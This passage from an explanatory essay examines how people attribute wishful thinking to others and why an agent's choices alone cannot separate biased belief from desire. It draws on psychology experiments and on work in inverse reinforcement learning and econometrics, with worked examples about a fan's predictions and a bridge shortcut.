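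A simplified example shows what happens in the optimistic model. Let the informant have seen ten matches, and let him say that the team will win whenever his average estimate of θ is at least 0.5. (In the original model his prediction is partly random, and he is more likely to predict a win the more probable he thinks it that θ is at least 0.5.) His prior is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(1, 1) treats every value of θ as equally likely. Someone who started from there and saw five wins and one defeat would reach Beta(6, 2), so a fan with that prior treats his hope as though it were six extra matches. With a prior of Beta($a$, $b$), his estimate after $e$ wins in ten matches is

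$$\frac{a + e}{a + b + 10}$$

A neutral informant reaches 0.5 after five wins. A fan needs three, because (6 + 3)/18 = 0.5. A supporter of the opposing team, with a prior of Beta(2, 6), needs seven.

The listener starts with a uniform prior, which makes every record from 0 to 10 wins equally likely in her eyes. When the fan predicts a win, she learns only that he saw at least three. Those records average 6.5 wins, so her new estimate is (1 + 6.5)/12 = 0.625. The same calculation gives the other figures:

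| Informant | Prior | Wins needed to predict a victory | Listener's estimate if he predicts victory | Listener's estimate if he predicts defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan of the team | Beta(6, 2) | 3 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Neutral | Beta(1, 1) | 5 | 0.708 | 0.250 |
| Fan of the opponents | Beta(2, 6) | 7 | 0.792 | 0.333 |

A listener learns most when an informant predicts what he does not want. An opposing fan must have seen a strong record to predict that the team will win, and the team's own fan must have seen a poor one to predict that it will lose. With a prior of Beta(12, 2), a fan would predict victory even after ten defeats, so the listener would learn nothing from his prediction and her estimate would stay at 0.5.

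### Bets for and against one's own team

The second experiment of 2017 tested this pattern on 120 people. They read about a student who had seen the last ten matches between two college football teams and secretly bet £100 online on one of them. Some participants read that he attended the college he bet on, others that he attended the opposing college, and the rest that he attended a different college and did not care who won. Everyone then estimated the chance that the team he bet on would win.

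The bet persuaded people most when the student had bet against his own college, and least when he had bet on it. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman found that estimates were 0.80 standard deviations higher (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 1.27) when the student was neutral than when he bet on his own college. They were a further 0.67 higher (0.21 to 1.14) when he bet against it. Psychologists generally regard differences of this size as medium to large, but the intervals are wide, and effects near the lower ends would be small.

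In an earlier version from 2015, a fan stated his prediction aloud instead of betting. Participants already knew the results of the last five matches. A fan who predicted that the stronger team would win changed participants' estimates more if he supported the weaker team. Each participant saw every combination of loyalty and prediction, and Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman acknowledged that this might have drawn attention to the fan's wishes. In 2017, each participant saw only one bet, so they could not compare one student with another.

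These results fit an optimistic theory of mind, but they are weaker evidence for it than the judgements about Josh. The student's wishes could affect his bet without affecting his belief. Suppose the odds are even and backing his own college is worth an extra £20 to him in enjoyment. He will then prefer that bet to one on the opponents whenever he thinks his college has more than a 45% chance of winning. A listener who knew this would discount his bet even if they took his beliefs to be perfectly objective. Similarly, the fan who spoke aloud may just have been cheering for his team.

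The size of the predicted effects is not independent evidence either, because in 2015 Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman fitted the mean and variance of the fan's prior to the results of each experiment. The relevant comparison is between the optimistic model, which can produce the observed order, and their rational model, which predicts no difference.

### How much control others seem to have

A broader difference in how people think about themselves and others may help explain the gap between Josh and the players. In *People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs Than They Themselves Do*, Cusimano and Goodwin (2020) asked people how much they could change a particular belief at will, and how much someone else could. In seven studies, people attributed more control to others than to themselves. The studies had more than 3,500 participants in total, according to Dolan (2020) in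 *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs than they themselves are*. The beliefs ranged from whether God exists to whether social media has been bad for dating.

The difference appeared even when the other person held the same belief, so it can't just be that people think those who disagree with them are stubborn. It also appeared when the other person was a close friend or partner. Cusimano and Goodwin found no sign that it came from a wish to make a good impression or to feel superior.

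Their explanation is that people thinking about their own beliefs tend to recall the evidence for them, and this evidence makes them feel hard to change. When people think about someone else's beliefs, they rely on a general idea of belief that omits this constraint. Participants' written reasons fit this account. They cited evidence and arguments when explaining their own lack of control, but were more likely to say of others that anyone can believe whatever they choose.

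Someone playing the marble game might likewise look only at the board, while someone thinking about Josh may fall back on a general idea that people believe what suits them. Neither pair of researchers tested this connection, and there are reasons for caution. Participants could see exactly what evidence Josh had, and the beliefs they attributed to him followed it closely. Wishful thinking can also be involuntary, as it is in Brunnermeier and Parker's model.

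The studies show that people judge themselves and others differently, but not which judgement is right. Cusimano told Dolan that other psychological research supports people's sense that they have little control over their own beliefs, but that psychologists have not settled the question.

### More than one kind of belief

Both models by Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman give a person one belief about each question, which may be biased. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, propose that people attribute at least two kinds of belief to one another. Some serve mainly to represent the world accurately, while others serve purposes such as showing loyalty or coping with emotion. The researchers tested the idea in three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States.

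In one story from the first study, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity, but he still believes John is innocent. Some participants read that the accusation did not fit what Adam knew about John, and that strong evidence would change his mind. Others read that he wanted to be a loyal friend and would resist even strong evidence. Participants who read the loyalty version were more likely to say that Adam "believes" rather than "thinks" that John is innocent, and that he "decided to believe" it rather than "decided whether to believe" it. They were also less willing to describe his belief as a probability. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how confident participants thought Adam was.

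The second study tested the reverse inference, from how people state a belief to how they hold it. For instance, two people agree that there is alien life on Earth, but one states it flatly and the other says there is a 98% chance. Participants thought the person who gave a probability was more likely to change their mind given contrary evidence, and more interested in having accurate beliefs. They drew the same conclusions about someone who said "I think" instead of "I believe".

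In the third study, participants judged which of the two people had later performed some action. The action might be an anonymous donation of $1,000 to scientists studying threats from alien life, which is worthwhile only if the belief is true, or speaking publicly for a group of alien enthusiasts, which shows commitment whether or not it is true. Participants were more inclined to attribute the donation than the public speaking to the person who gave a probability. But on average they thought the person who stated the belief flatly was more likely to have done either, probably because that person seemed more certain.

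This could be the same phenomenon that Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman found. On what Vesga and colleagues call the "masked" belief hypothesis, people attribute only one kind of belief and recognise that loyalty or emotion can distort it. That is close to an optimistic theory of mind. Vesga and colleagues doubt that this hypothesis fully explains their findings, partly because of a 2021 study by Cusimano and Lombrozo. Many people in that study thought that a person *should* hold the more loyal belief, and judged it better justified than the one the evidence supported, which they would be less likely to do if they saw it as a distortion. However, Vesga and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their studies to separate the two accounts, and they leave open whether the two kinds of belief are distinct or are ends of a continuum. The effects were also fairly small.

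The two accounts lead to different predictions about what Adam will do. If loyalty has raised his confidence in a single belief, he should be more willing to let John handle his money. If his loyal belief is a different kind of belief, he may sincerely defend John in public and still keep him away from the money. An observer who represents Adam's belief as one probability can explain this combination only by supposing that Adam is lying or has some other reason for keeping John away.

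The distinction also affects how to read the football experiments. Vesga and colleagues give examples of both kinds of action: an anonymous bet succeeds only if the belief is true, while a Facebook post can show loyalty regardless. Participants in the 2017 experiment still discounted a fan's secret bet, so public displays of loyalty cannot explain that result, though private enjoyment of the bet could.

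### Whether a machine should copy the assumption

A machine may need to predict how people will judge one another. To estimate how far a jury will trust a witness who stands to gain from the verdict, for example, it should account for the jury's assumptions about bias, even if those assumptions are wrong. If the experiments with Josh and the students are a fair guide, an optimistic theory of mind is the better model for such predictions.

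For a machine, predicting what Josh believes is a different problem from predicting what observers think he believes. In the marble game, a rational theory of mind would have predicted the players' beliefs better than an optimistic one, but the optimistic one would have better predicted what observers thought those beliefs were. Researchers who tuned a model to match observers' judgements would therefore have chosen the wrong one for predicting the players' beliefs. For that purpose, they need to compare the model's answers with what the agents themselves believe.

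This does not mean that machines should always treat belief as objective. People may have learned to expect wishful thinking from situations where it is common, and we can learn little from one game with a dollar at stake about a fan's hopes for his team or a patient's hopes for a cure. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman think it goes too far to say that everyone suspects others of wishful thinking while nobody engages in it.

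A better reason not to copy the assumption is that people seem to apply it without regard to the stakes. They attributed the same shift to Josh whether he stood to gain $5 or $50. If real wishful thinking grows with the stakes, as the tilt predicts, a machine that did the same would discount too much when the stakes are low and too little when they are high.

If the listener in the football example wrongly assumes that an objective informant is a biased fan, she will put the probability of victory at 0.625 instead of 0.708 when he predicts a win. If she makes the opposite mistake and takes a biased fan to be objective, she will put it at 0.708 instead of 0.625. The error is 0.083 either way, and it is the same size when he predicts defeat. Neither assumption is the safer default here, so her choice should depend on how common such bias is among the people she listens to.

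The listener should also consider how much each informant knows. The experiments made every student equally knowledgeable, but fans usually watch more matches than other people do. A biased fan with a prior of Beta(6, 2) who has seen 40 matches would move the listener to 0.714 by predicting victory and to 0.226 by predicting defeat. Both shifts are slightly larger than a neutral informant who has seen ten matches would produce. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman warn that assuming bias lets people explain away a belief without considering the evidence behind it. A machine could make the same mistake with an engineer who wants her bridge to be safe and has inspected it more often than anyone else.

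The listener does not have to choose between the two assumptions. Suppose the fan has seen ten matches, and she thinks he is equally likely to be biased, with a prior of Beta(6, 2), or objective, with a prior of Beta(1, 1). If he predicts victory, her estimate of the team rises to 0.66 and the probability that he is biased rises to 57%, because a biased fan predicts victory more often. If he predicts defeat, her estimate of the team falls to 0.22 and the probability that he is biased falls to 38%. This assumes he is sincere. She would need another term in her model to account for an informant who tells her what she wants to hear.

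## Why choices alone cannot show that a belief is motivated

A listener may not be able to tell from a fan's actions whether the fan is biased, because a biased belief and a mild desire can lead to the same actions as an objective belief and a strong desire. Watching for longer may not distinguish the two cases.

Suppose Ana can walk to work the long way, which is worth 0 to her, or take a shortcut over a bridge that is sometimes closed. The shortcut is worth $V$ if the bridge is open and −1 if it is closed, because she has to turn back. Based on her evidence, the bridge has a 30% chance of being open. A colleague sees her take the shortcut and wonders how much she values it.

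If her belief is objective, she takes the shortcut only if $0.3V - 0.7 > 0$, so $V$ must exceed 2.33. Now suppose she tilts the odds towards the outcome she wants, with a coupling strength of 0.5. Her condition becomes

$$0.3\,e^{0.5V}\,V > 0.7\,e^{-0.5}$$

and $V$ need only exceed about 0.90. At that value she thinks the bridge is 53% likely to be open. (The utilities in the tilt are those of the option she is considering, as in Caplin and Leahy's version.)

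Seeing her every morning would not help the colleague much. If she follows the softmax rule with β = 1, she sometimes goes the long way, and he can count how often. But for each frequency there is an objective Ana and a tilted Ana who both fit:

| Value of the shortcut if her belief is objective | Value if her belief is tilted (ω = 0.5) | Share of mornings on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 0.90 | 50% |
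| 5 | 1.82 | 69% |
| 10 | 3.23 | 91% |

### The argument and its premises

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Behaviour reveals at most a policy, meaning what the agent would do in each situation.
2. A policy comes from a desire together with a way of forming beliefs and making plans.
3. Many such pairs give the same policy.
4. Therefore behaviour alone does not select one pair.

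Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Their "planner" is whatever turns an agent's reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's rationality and biases, including any effect of hope on belief. They assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment. Even so, every possible reward function fits every possible policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

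The bridge example is harder to dismiss than the proof because both versions of Ana resemble real people. A sceptic could accept the proof but consider it irrelevant, since nobody plans the way it describes.

Behaviour still provides some evidence. Suppose Ana always picks the option that looks better to her, but is a pessimist with a coupling strength of −0.5. She would never take the shortcut, however much she valued it, because a more valuable shortcut would make her more certain that the bridge was closed. Seeing her on the bridge rules out this hypothesis, but not objective belief or any degree of wishful thinking.

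### Trading belief against desire

Decision theorists met the same problem long before anyone built a machine to infer preferences. Suppose Ana believes the bridge has a 30% chance of being open, and she values taking the shortcut at 3 if it is open and −1 if it is closed. Her expected utility for the shortcut is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, so she prefers it to a sure 0. If we double the weight she gives to the open bridge and halve what she gains from it, the sum is still 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. The weights now total 1.3, so we divide them by 1.3 to get probabilities of about 46% and 54%. This lowers the expected utility to about 0.15, which is still above 0, so she makes the same choice.

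The trick works for any number of states and options. Pick any positive number $k(s)$ for each state, multiply the probability of the state by it, and divide every utility in that state by it:

$$\sum_s \frac{k(s)\,p(s)}{Z} \cdot \frac{u(a,s)}{k(s)} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

$Z$ is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every action $a$, so the ranking of actions does not change. Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, summarises the result as follows: in standard models, only the products of probabilities and utility scales affect decisions.

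The Ana who believes 46% could be a wishful thinker. If she values the shortcut at 1.5 and her evidence supports 30%, a coupling strength of about 0.28 gives this belief. Her choice on the bridge is the same as that of an objective Ana who values the shortcut at 3.

A bet alone cannot show how likely Ana thinks it is that the bridge is open, because the value of money to her may depend on whether it is. Suppose she will pay up to £4.62 for a ticket that pays £10 if the bridge is open. She would pay that much if she thought there was a 46% chance it was open and valued money equally in both cases. She would also pay that much if she thought the chance was 30% but a pound was worth twice as much to her with the bridge open, perhaps because all the good shops are across the river.

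This is a case of state-dependent utility, in which the value of the same prize depends on the state of the world. The classic method of deriving a person's probabilities from her choices gives a unique answer only under the assumption that utility does not depend on the state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the axioms about choice do not imply this assumption, and that without it infinitely many probability measures fit the same preferences.

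Two Anas who always take the same route can still differ in what they believe. An Ana who thinks the bridge has a 46% chance of being open will be less surprised to find it open than one who thinks the chance is 30%. The definition of motivated belief also depends on there being such a difference, since it concerns what would happen to Ana's belief if her desire changed. Someone who thinks beliefs are only a convenient way to summarise choices might deny that the two Anas differ, and say that whether her belief is motivated has no answer beyond the choices themselves. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* disagrees, and holds that theories which determine the same preferences are not always psychologically equivalent.

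### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. They find that some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd. In Ana's case, three of them would be:

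- She wants nothing, and a fixed rule dictates everything she does.
- At each moment she wants to do precisely what she is about to do, and she always does what she wants.
- At each moment she wants to avoid precisely what she is about to do, and she always does what she wants least.

Any program that describes Ana's desires and her planner is enough to work out her policy. Given the policy, each absurd explanation takes only a few more lines, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation.

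Even if the observer somehow finds the right explanation, another one predicts exactly the same behaviour and takes barely any more code to describe. In it, all Ana's desires are reversed, and her planner reverses them back before it does anything. This Ana hates arriving on time but always does what gets her there on time.

These results depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward are short. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, but this effect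 seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of the human planner would have to include that difference.

An observer who valued simplicity enough to let it decide between objective belief and the tilt should prefer the fixed rule to both. Objective belief has one fewer number to describe than the tilt, because it sets ω to zero, but the fixed rule is simpler still.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physics, where picking the wrong one of two theories that always make the same predictions would do no harm. Two accounts of Ana may predict the same walk to work, but a machine meant to help her would have to know whether the shortcut was worth 5 to her or 1.82.

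### The principle of charity

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and an observer cannot learn them from behaviour alone. They think people must share some such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes.

Philosophers have long defended an assumption of this kind, the principle of charity. Under this principle, an interpreter should understand other people, as far as possible, as rational agents whose beliefs mostly fit their evidence. This rules out the interpretation that Ana hates punctuality and always acts against her own aims. It also seems to give the colleague a reason to presume that Ana's belief about the bridge is objective.

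But the colleague can be charitable about her desires as well. Suppose the shortcut saves her ten minutes if the bridge is open and costs her ten if it is closed. If she cares only about time, $V$ is 1, and with an objective belief she would go the long way. He can explain her taking the shortcut by supposing either that her belief is objective and she wants something else, such as the view from the bridge, or that she cares only about time and her belief is too hopeful, which requires a coupling strength of only 0.5. Charity alone does not tell him which explanation to choose.

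Under the tilt, Ana is rational enough to have beliefs and still be wrong about the bridge for wishful reasons. Every belief in which she has no stake is objective, and the others still move with the evidence. A defender could say that charity is more than a useful guess, because there would be no good reason to call someone's mental states beliefs if they did not respond to evidence. But this argument is about a person's beliefs in general, so it leaves room for exceptions such as Ana's belief about the bridge.

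People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A colleague can sensibly start with charity and presume that Ana's belief is objective, but that presumption is not evidence that it is.

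### What econometricians assume

Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices over time have to make such assumptions explicit. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the economists' methods alongside those of machine learning. They find that the two fields use nearly the same mathematics and face the same problem, which is that there are more unknowns than a policy can determine.

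In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, the policy provides only 20 independent numbers, two probabilities for each state. The explanation has 301 unknowns: 30 rewards (one for each action in each state), 270 numbers for the agent's beliefs about where each action leads (nine for each of the 30 combinations), and a discount factor.

Econometricians remove most of the unknowns with rational expectations, the assumption that agents' beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate the 270 numbers by recording what happens after each action. They often take the discount factor as known too. That leaves 30 unknown rewards and only 20 facts to determine them, so researchers might assume the reward of one action in each state, such as earning nothing after leaving a market. The 20 facts then determine the other 20 rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that this last assumption is far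 from harmless. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its other rewards will be wrong and so may its predictions for new circumstances.

Rational expectations is a stronger assumption than objective belief, because an objective belief can be false. It also makes motivated belief impossible to detect. If Ana values the shortcut at 1.82 and hope has tilted her belief, a researcher who assumes rational expectations will infer that she values it at 5, mistaking all the effect of hope on her belief for extra desire.

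Many newer machine learning methods work directly from records of states, actions and the states that followed, without explicitly modeling what the agent believes. Rawat and Rust point out that these "model-free" methods still assume rational expectations, since they use what usually happened in place of what the agent expected to happen.

Researchers can also infer beliefs from known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. Researchers can reasonably assume that a player's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, they can then infer from the players' choices how the players think serve direction affects their chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that players serve suboptimally because these beliefs are distorted.

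The same approach would work on the bridge. If the colleague knew that the shortcut was worth 1.5 to Ana, her taking it would show that she thought the chance of an open bridge was above 40%, when the evidence supports 30%. However, this would show only that her estimate was too high, not that hope had raised it. She might be just as optimistic about bridges she never uses, and a tennis player may simply have learned the wrong lesson from past matches.

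The estimates can still be useful. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict accurately how the treatment group would behave. Rawat and Rust also cite proofs that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every explanation that fits the data. An observer who needs only those predictions doesn't have to determine whether a belief is motivated.

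### Watching the agent in different situations

Perhaps the colleague has watched Ana in too few situations. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguities that no experiment can remove from those that better-chosen experiments can. No experiment could show whether an agent counts her rewards in dollars or cents, because she acts the same either way. Other reward functions lead to the same behavior in one environment but different behavior in another. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove this second kind of ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if an agent follows a softmax policy, observing her in two sufficiently different environments reveals her rewards up to a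 constant.

Both results identify an agent's desires by assuming that she has correct beliefs about her environment and acts optimally on them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that uncertainty about the agent's rationality creates a further ambiguity, which observing her in many tasks may not remove.

In the bridge example, suppose the chance that the bridge is open varies from day to day, and Ana always knows the chance and takes the option that looks better to her. An objective Ana who values the shortcut at 2.33 takes it whenever the chance is above 30%. A tilted Ana who values it at 0.90 does the same, because the tilt multiplies her odds by the same factor every day, so we can't tell the two apart by their choices.

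If they follow the softmax rule instead, they can take the shortcut at different frequencies. An objective Ana with a value of 5 and a tilted one with a value of 1.82 both take the shortcut on 69% of mornings when the chance is 30%. When it is 60%, the objective Ana takes it on 93% and the tilted Ana on 81%. But the colleague can use this difference only if he knows exactly how people make random mistakes, and the softmax rule is itself an assumption about that.

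Changing the stakes can help the colleague tell objective Ana from tilted Ana only if the colleague knows what the new stakes are worth to her. Suppose a café at the far end of the bridge starts giving a free coffee to everyone who crosses, and Ana values the coffee at 1. The objective Ana who valued the shortcut at 2.33 will now take it whenever the chance that the bridge is open is above 23%. The tilted Ana who valued the shortcut at 0.90 will take it whenever the chance is above 11%, because the coffee also gives her more motive to believe that the bridge is open. But an objective Ana who valued the coffee at 5.8 would also take the shortcut whenever the chance is above 11%.

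This holds for every gamble that Ana compares with a sure 0. With a tilted belief, she accepts a gamble if

$$\sum_s p(s)\,e^{\omega u(s)}\,u(s) > 0$$

This is also the condition for an objective agent whose utility is $u\,e^{\omega u}$ in place of $u$. Such an agent can prefer a larger loss to a smaller one. With ω at 0.5, a loss that the tilted Ana values at −2 is worth −0.74 to her objective counterpart, and a loss of −4 is worth −0.54. If Ana accepted gambles that made sense only with such preferences, a colleague who was sure that nobody prefers a larger loss could reject the hypothesis that her beliefs are objective. He would be relying on a very plausible assumption about desire.

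Choices between two risky options give him a little more evidence. The tilted Ana distorts her beliefs differently for each option, which can lead her to violate expected utility theory. That would be evidence that she is not an objective agent who follows the theory. But someone with objective beliefs and an unusual attitude to risk could make the same choices.

### Asking what the agent believes

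The colleague could also ask Ana how likely she thinks the bridge is to be open. If she says 30% and takes the shortcut anyway, he has reason to think she values it highly. If she says 53%, a mild desire is enough to explain the trip. Her answer gives him evidence about her belief even if he doesn't know $V$, which he couldn't learn from watching her walk, however often he did so.

However, an answer is also behaviour, and the colleague needs an account of how beliefs lead to answers. Ana might say 53% to justify a decision she has already made, or because she treats anything uncertain as roughly fifty-fifty. If Vesga and colleagues are right about how people understand one another, someone can also sincerely profess a belief that she would not act on. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Paying Ana for accuracy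 would give her a reason to be careful, but it would also turn her answer into a bet, and how she bets depends on what money is worth to her in each state.

Still, assuming that people report their beliefs fairly honestly when they have no reason not to is much weaker than assuming that their beliefs are true. It allows Ana's beliefs to be wrong or wishful. The colleague can partly test it by asking her about matters where he already has good reason to know what she thinks.

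Even an honest answer of 53% would not show that her belief was motivated, since she may have evidence that the colleague lacks, or she may be just as optimistic about everything else. The colleague would need an experiment designed to rule out these explanations.

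## Learning goals from people whose hopes distort their beliefs

A machine often has to choose a model of a person without experimenting on them. Robots and driving software that learn goals by inverse reinforcement learning usually treat people as noisily rational, meaning they follow the softmax rule and know how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much this assumption matters when the person is biased, and how much an observer who knows the bias can learn from that person. They used simulated people because an experimenter cannot assign a bias to a real person or check the inferred goals against what that person actually wants.

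### A planner that expects good outcomes

One of the biases they simulated is the exponential tilt, adapted to decisions that unfold over many steps. A rational agent in a Markov decision process can find the value of each state by value iteration. It starts by valuing every state at zero, then repeatedly updates each value from those of the states that could come next. The optimistic planner does the same with distorted probabilities:

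$$P^{\omega}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\; e^{\omega\,[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')]}$$

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P^{\omega}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

In round $i$, the planner tilts the true probability of each next state according to that state's utility, which is the reward for reaching it plus the discounted value of being there. The planner then picks the best action under the tilted probabilities. It uses the new values in the next round and stops when they converge.

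The distortion builds up along the way. Suppose Ana wants to reach a café that is worth 2 to her, and the route crosses two bridges, each with a 50% chance of being open. If either is closed, she gets nothing. Set ω to 0.5 and ignore discounting. At the second bridge, she would estimate a 73% chance that it is open, so she values getting that far at 1.46, when it should be worth 1. This inflated value raises her estimate for the first bridge to 68%. She plans as though she had a 49% chance of reaching the café, but her real chance is 25%.

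### Why a wishful person can be easier to read

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to either of two states. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible sizes, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule with the correct model of the agent, including the value of ω. Its score was the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true rewards. Lower is better, and an observer that gave all 64 reward functions equal probability would score 4.16.

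They compared a perfectly rational planner with eight biased ones, including short-sighted planners and planners that overestimate their control over events. With 30 steps of behaviour and each bias set to its most informative strength, seven of the eight biases made the rewards easier to infer than rational behaviour did. Optimism with ω = 3.16 made them easiest to infer.

A second simulation shows why. The agent crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 25 squares with a hole and two rewards, and slips sideways on 20% of its moves. On some squares beside the hole, a rational agent steps away from it whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from that move. The optimist heads straight for the larger reward because it plans as though it could not slip. Falling in carries a penalty of 10, and with ω at 3.16, a difference of 10 in value multiplies the odds the optimist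 gives the better outcome by more than 10 trillion.

The general measure is mutual information, which is how much the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the rewards. Random mistakes can increase it too. A rational agent always chooses a positive reward over nothing, whatever the reward's size, while a softmax agent chooses it more often the larger it is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, softmax behaviour identifies the reward exactly even though rational behaviour reveals nothing about it.

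Ana's single bridge, which has a 30% chance of being open, shows how wishful thinking can make her goals easier to learn. Suppose her colleague knows that the shortcut is worth either 1.82 or 5 to her, and that she follows the softmax rule with β = 1. If her belief is objective, she takes the shortcut on 46% of mornings when it is worth 1.82 and 69% when it is worth 5. If she is wishful, with ω = 0.5, she takes it on 69% and 99% of mornings, which makes the two values much easier to tell apart. When the shortcut is worth more, the wishful Ana not only has more to gain but also becomes more confident that the bridge is open.

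However, if the two possible values were 5 and 10, the wishful Ana would take the shortcut nearly every morning in both cases. The objective Ana would take it on 69% or 91% of mornings, so her value would be easier to infer. In the simulations, too, bias sometimes made inference easier and sometimes harder. Many strengths of bias, especially the extreme ones, made the rewards harder to infer, and the headline result compares only the best setting of each. An ω of 3.16 is also a very strong bias. If two outcomes differ in value by 1, it raises the believed chance of the better one from 10% to 72%.

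The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, where the bias was short-sightedness. A driver who planned seven steps ahead made the same manoeuvre under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. The observer learned about half of what there was to know when the driver planned only three steps ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

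### Mistaking a biased person for a noisily rational one

All of this depends on the observer knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every agent as noisily rational, with β = 10, its inferences became far worse. The loss was much larger than any difference between one bias and another, and in some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

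An observer who wrongly assumes that a person's beliefs are objective can be worse off with evidence than without it. Suppose Ana is wishful and values the shortcut at 1.82, and her colleague sees her take it on 21 of 30 mornings. He thinks her belief is objective, so he would expect about 14 such mornings if the value were 1.82 and 21 if it were 5. He started out undecided between the two values and is now 97% sure that the value is 5. His log loss has risen from 0.69 to 3.5, and it would keep rising if he watched for longer. A colleague who knew that ω was 0.5 would be practically certain of the right value after the same 30 mornings.

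The observer's model may not have to be exact. In many of the simulations, an observer that modeled the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues also found that modeling the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than modeling none. However, each simulated agent had only one bias, and real people have several at once.

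### Optimism that nobody meant to include

Some algorithms attribute optimism to people by accident. The best-known case is planning as inference, which replaces the question "what should I do?" with "given that everything goes well, what did I probably do?" Each step has a variable that equals 1 if the step is "optimal". The probability that it equals 1 is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward for that step after subtracting a constant so that no reward is above zero. The algorithm sets all these variables to 1 and infers the actions by Bayes' rule. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this approach is appealing because planning and inverse reinforcement learning become two questions about one model, and new techniques for approximate inference may help with both.

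The difficulty is that supposing success changes more than the inferred actions. If we hear that a gambler went home rich, we conclude that he probably bet boldly, but also that he was probably lucky. Let $W(s')$ be the probability that every later step is optimal, starting from state $s'$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of moving to $s'$, given success, is

$$P(s' \mid s,a,\text{success}) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s')}{\sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s,a)\,W(s'')}$$

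If we write $V(s')$ for $\ln W(s')$, the numerator becomes $P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$. This is the exponential tilt, with ω equal to 1 and future value in place of utility. The value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$$

An ordinary planner would add the average of $V(s')$ to the reward. This planner adds the logarithm of the average of $\exp(V(s'))$, which is never smaller than the ordinary average and gives extra weight to the best outcomes, so it seeks out risk.

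Suppose the shortcut is worth 1 to Ana if the bridge is open and −1 if it is closed. The shortcut's true expected utility is −0.4, so she should go the long way, which is worth 0. A planner of this kind values the shortcut at $\ln(0.3e + 0.7e^{-1})$, or 0.07, so it slightly prefers the shortcut to the long way. It also infers a 76% chance that the bridge is open.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) attributes the problem to an assumption that the agent can influence the world as well as its own actions, but incurs a penalty for moving the world's probabilities away from their true values. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker makes the same trade-off with her beliefs. With the bridge's probability at 76%, the shortcut appears to be worth 0.52, and subtracting a penalty of 0.45 for the distortion leaves the planner's value of 0.07. Work on describing self-deception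 and work on making planning easier to compute have arrived at the same formula.

An observer that uses such a model to infer a person's goals from their actions attributes the model's tilt to the person. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does this when it weights whole paths by the exponential of their total reward and the outcomes of actions are uncertain. If Ana took the shortcut on 52% of mornings, an observer using this method would infer that it was worth 1 to her. An observer that combined the softmax rule with objective belief would infer 2.6. The estimates differ only because of the algorithm, since neither observer has any evidence about whether Ana is wishful.

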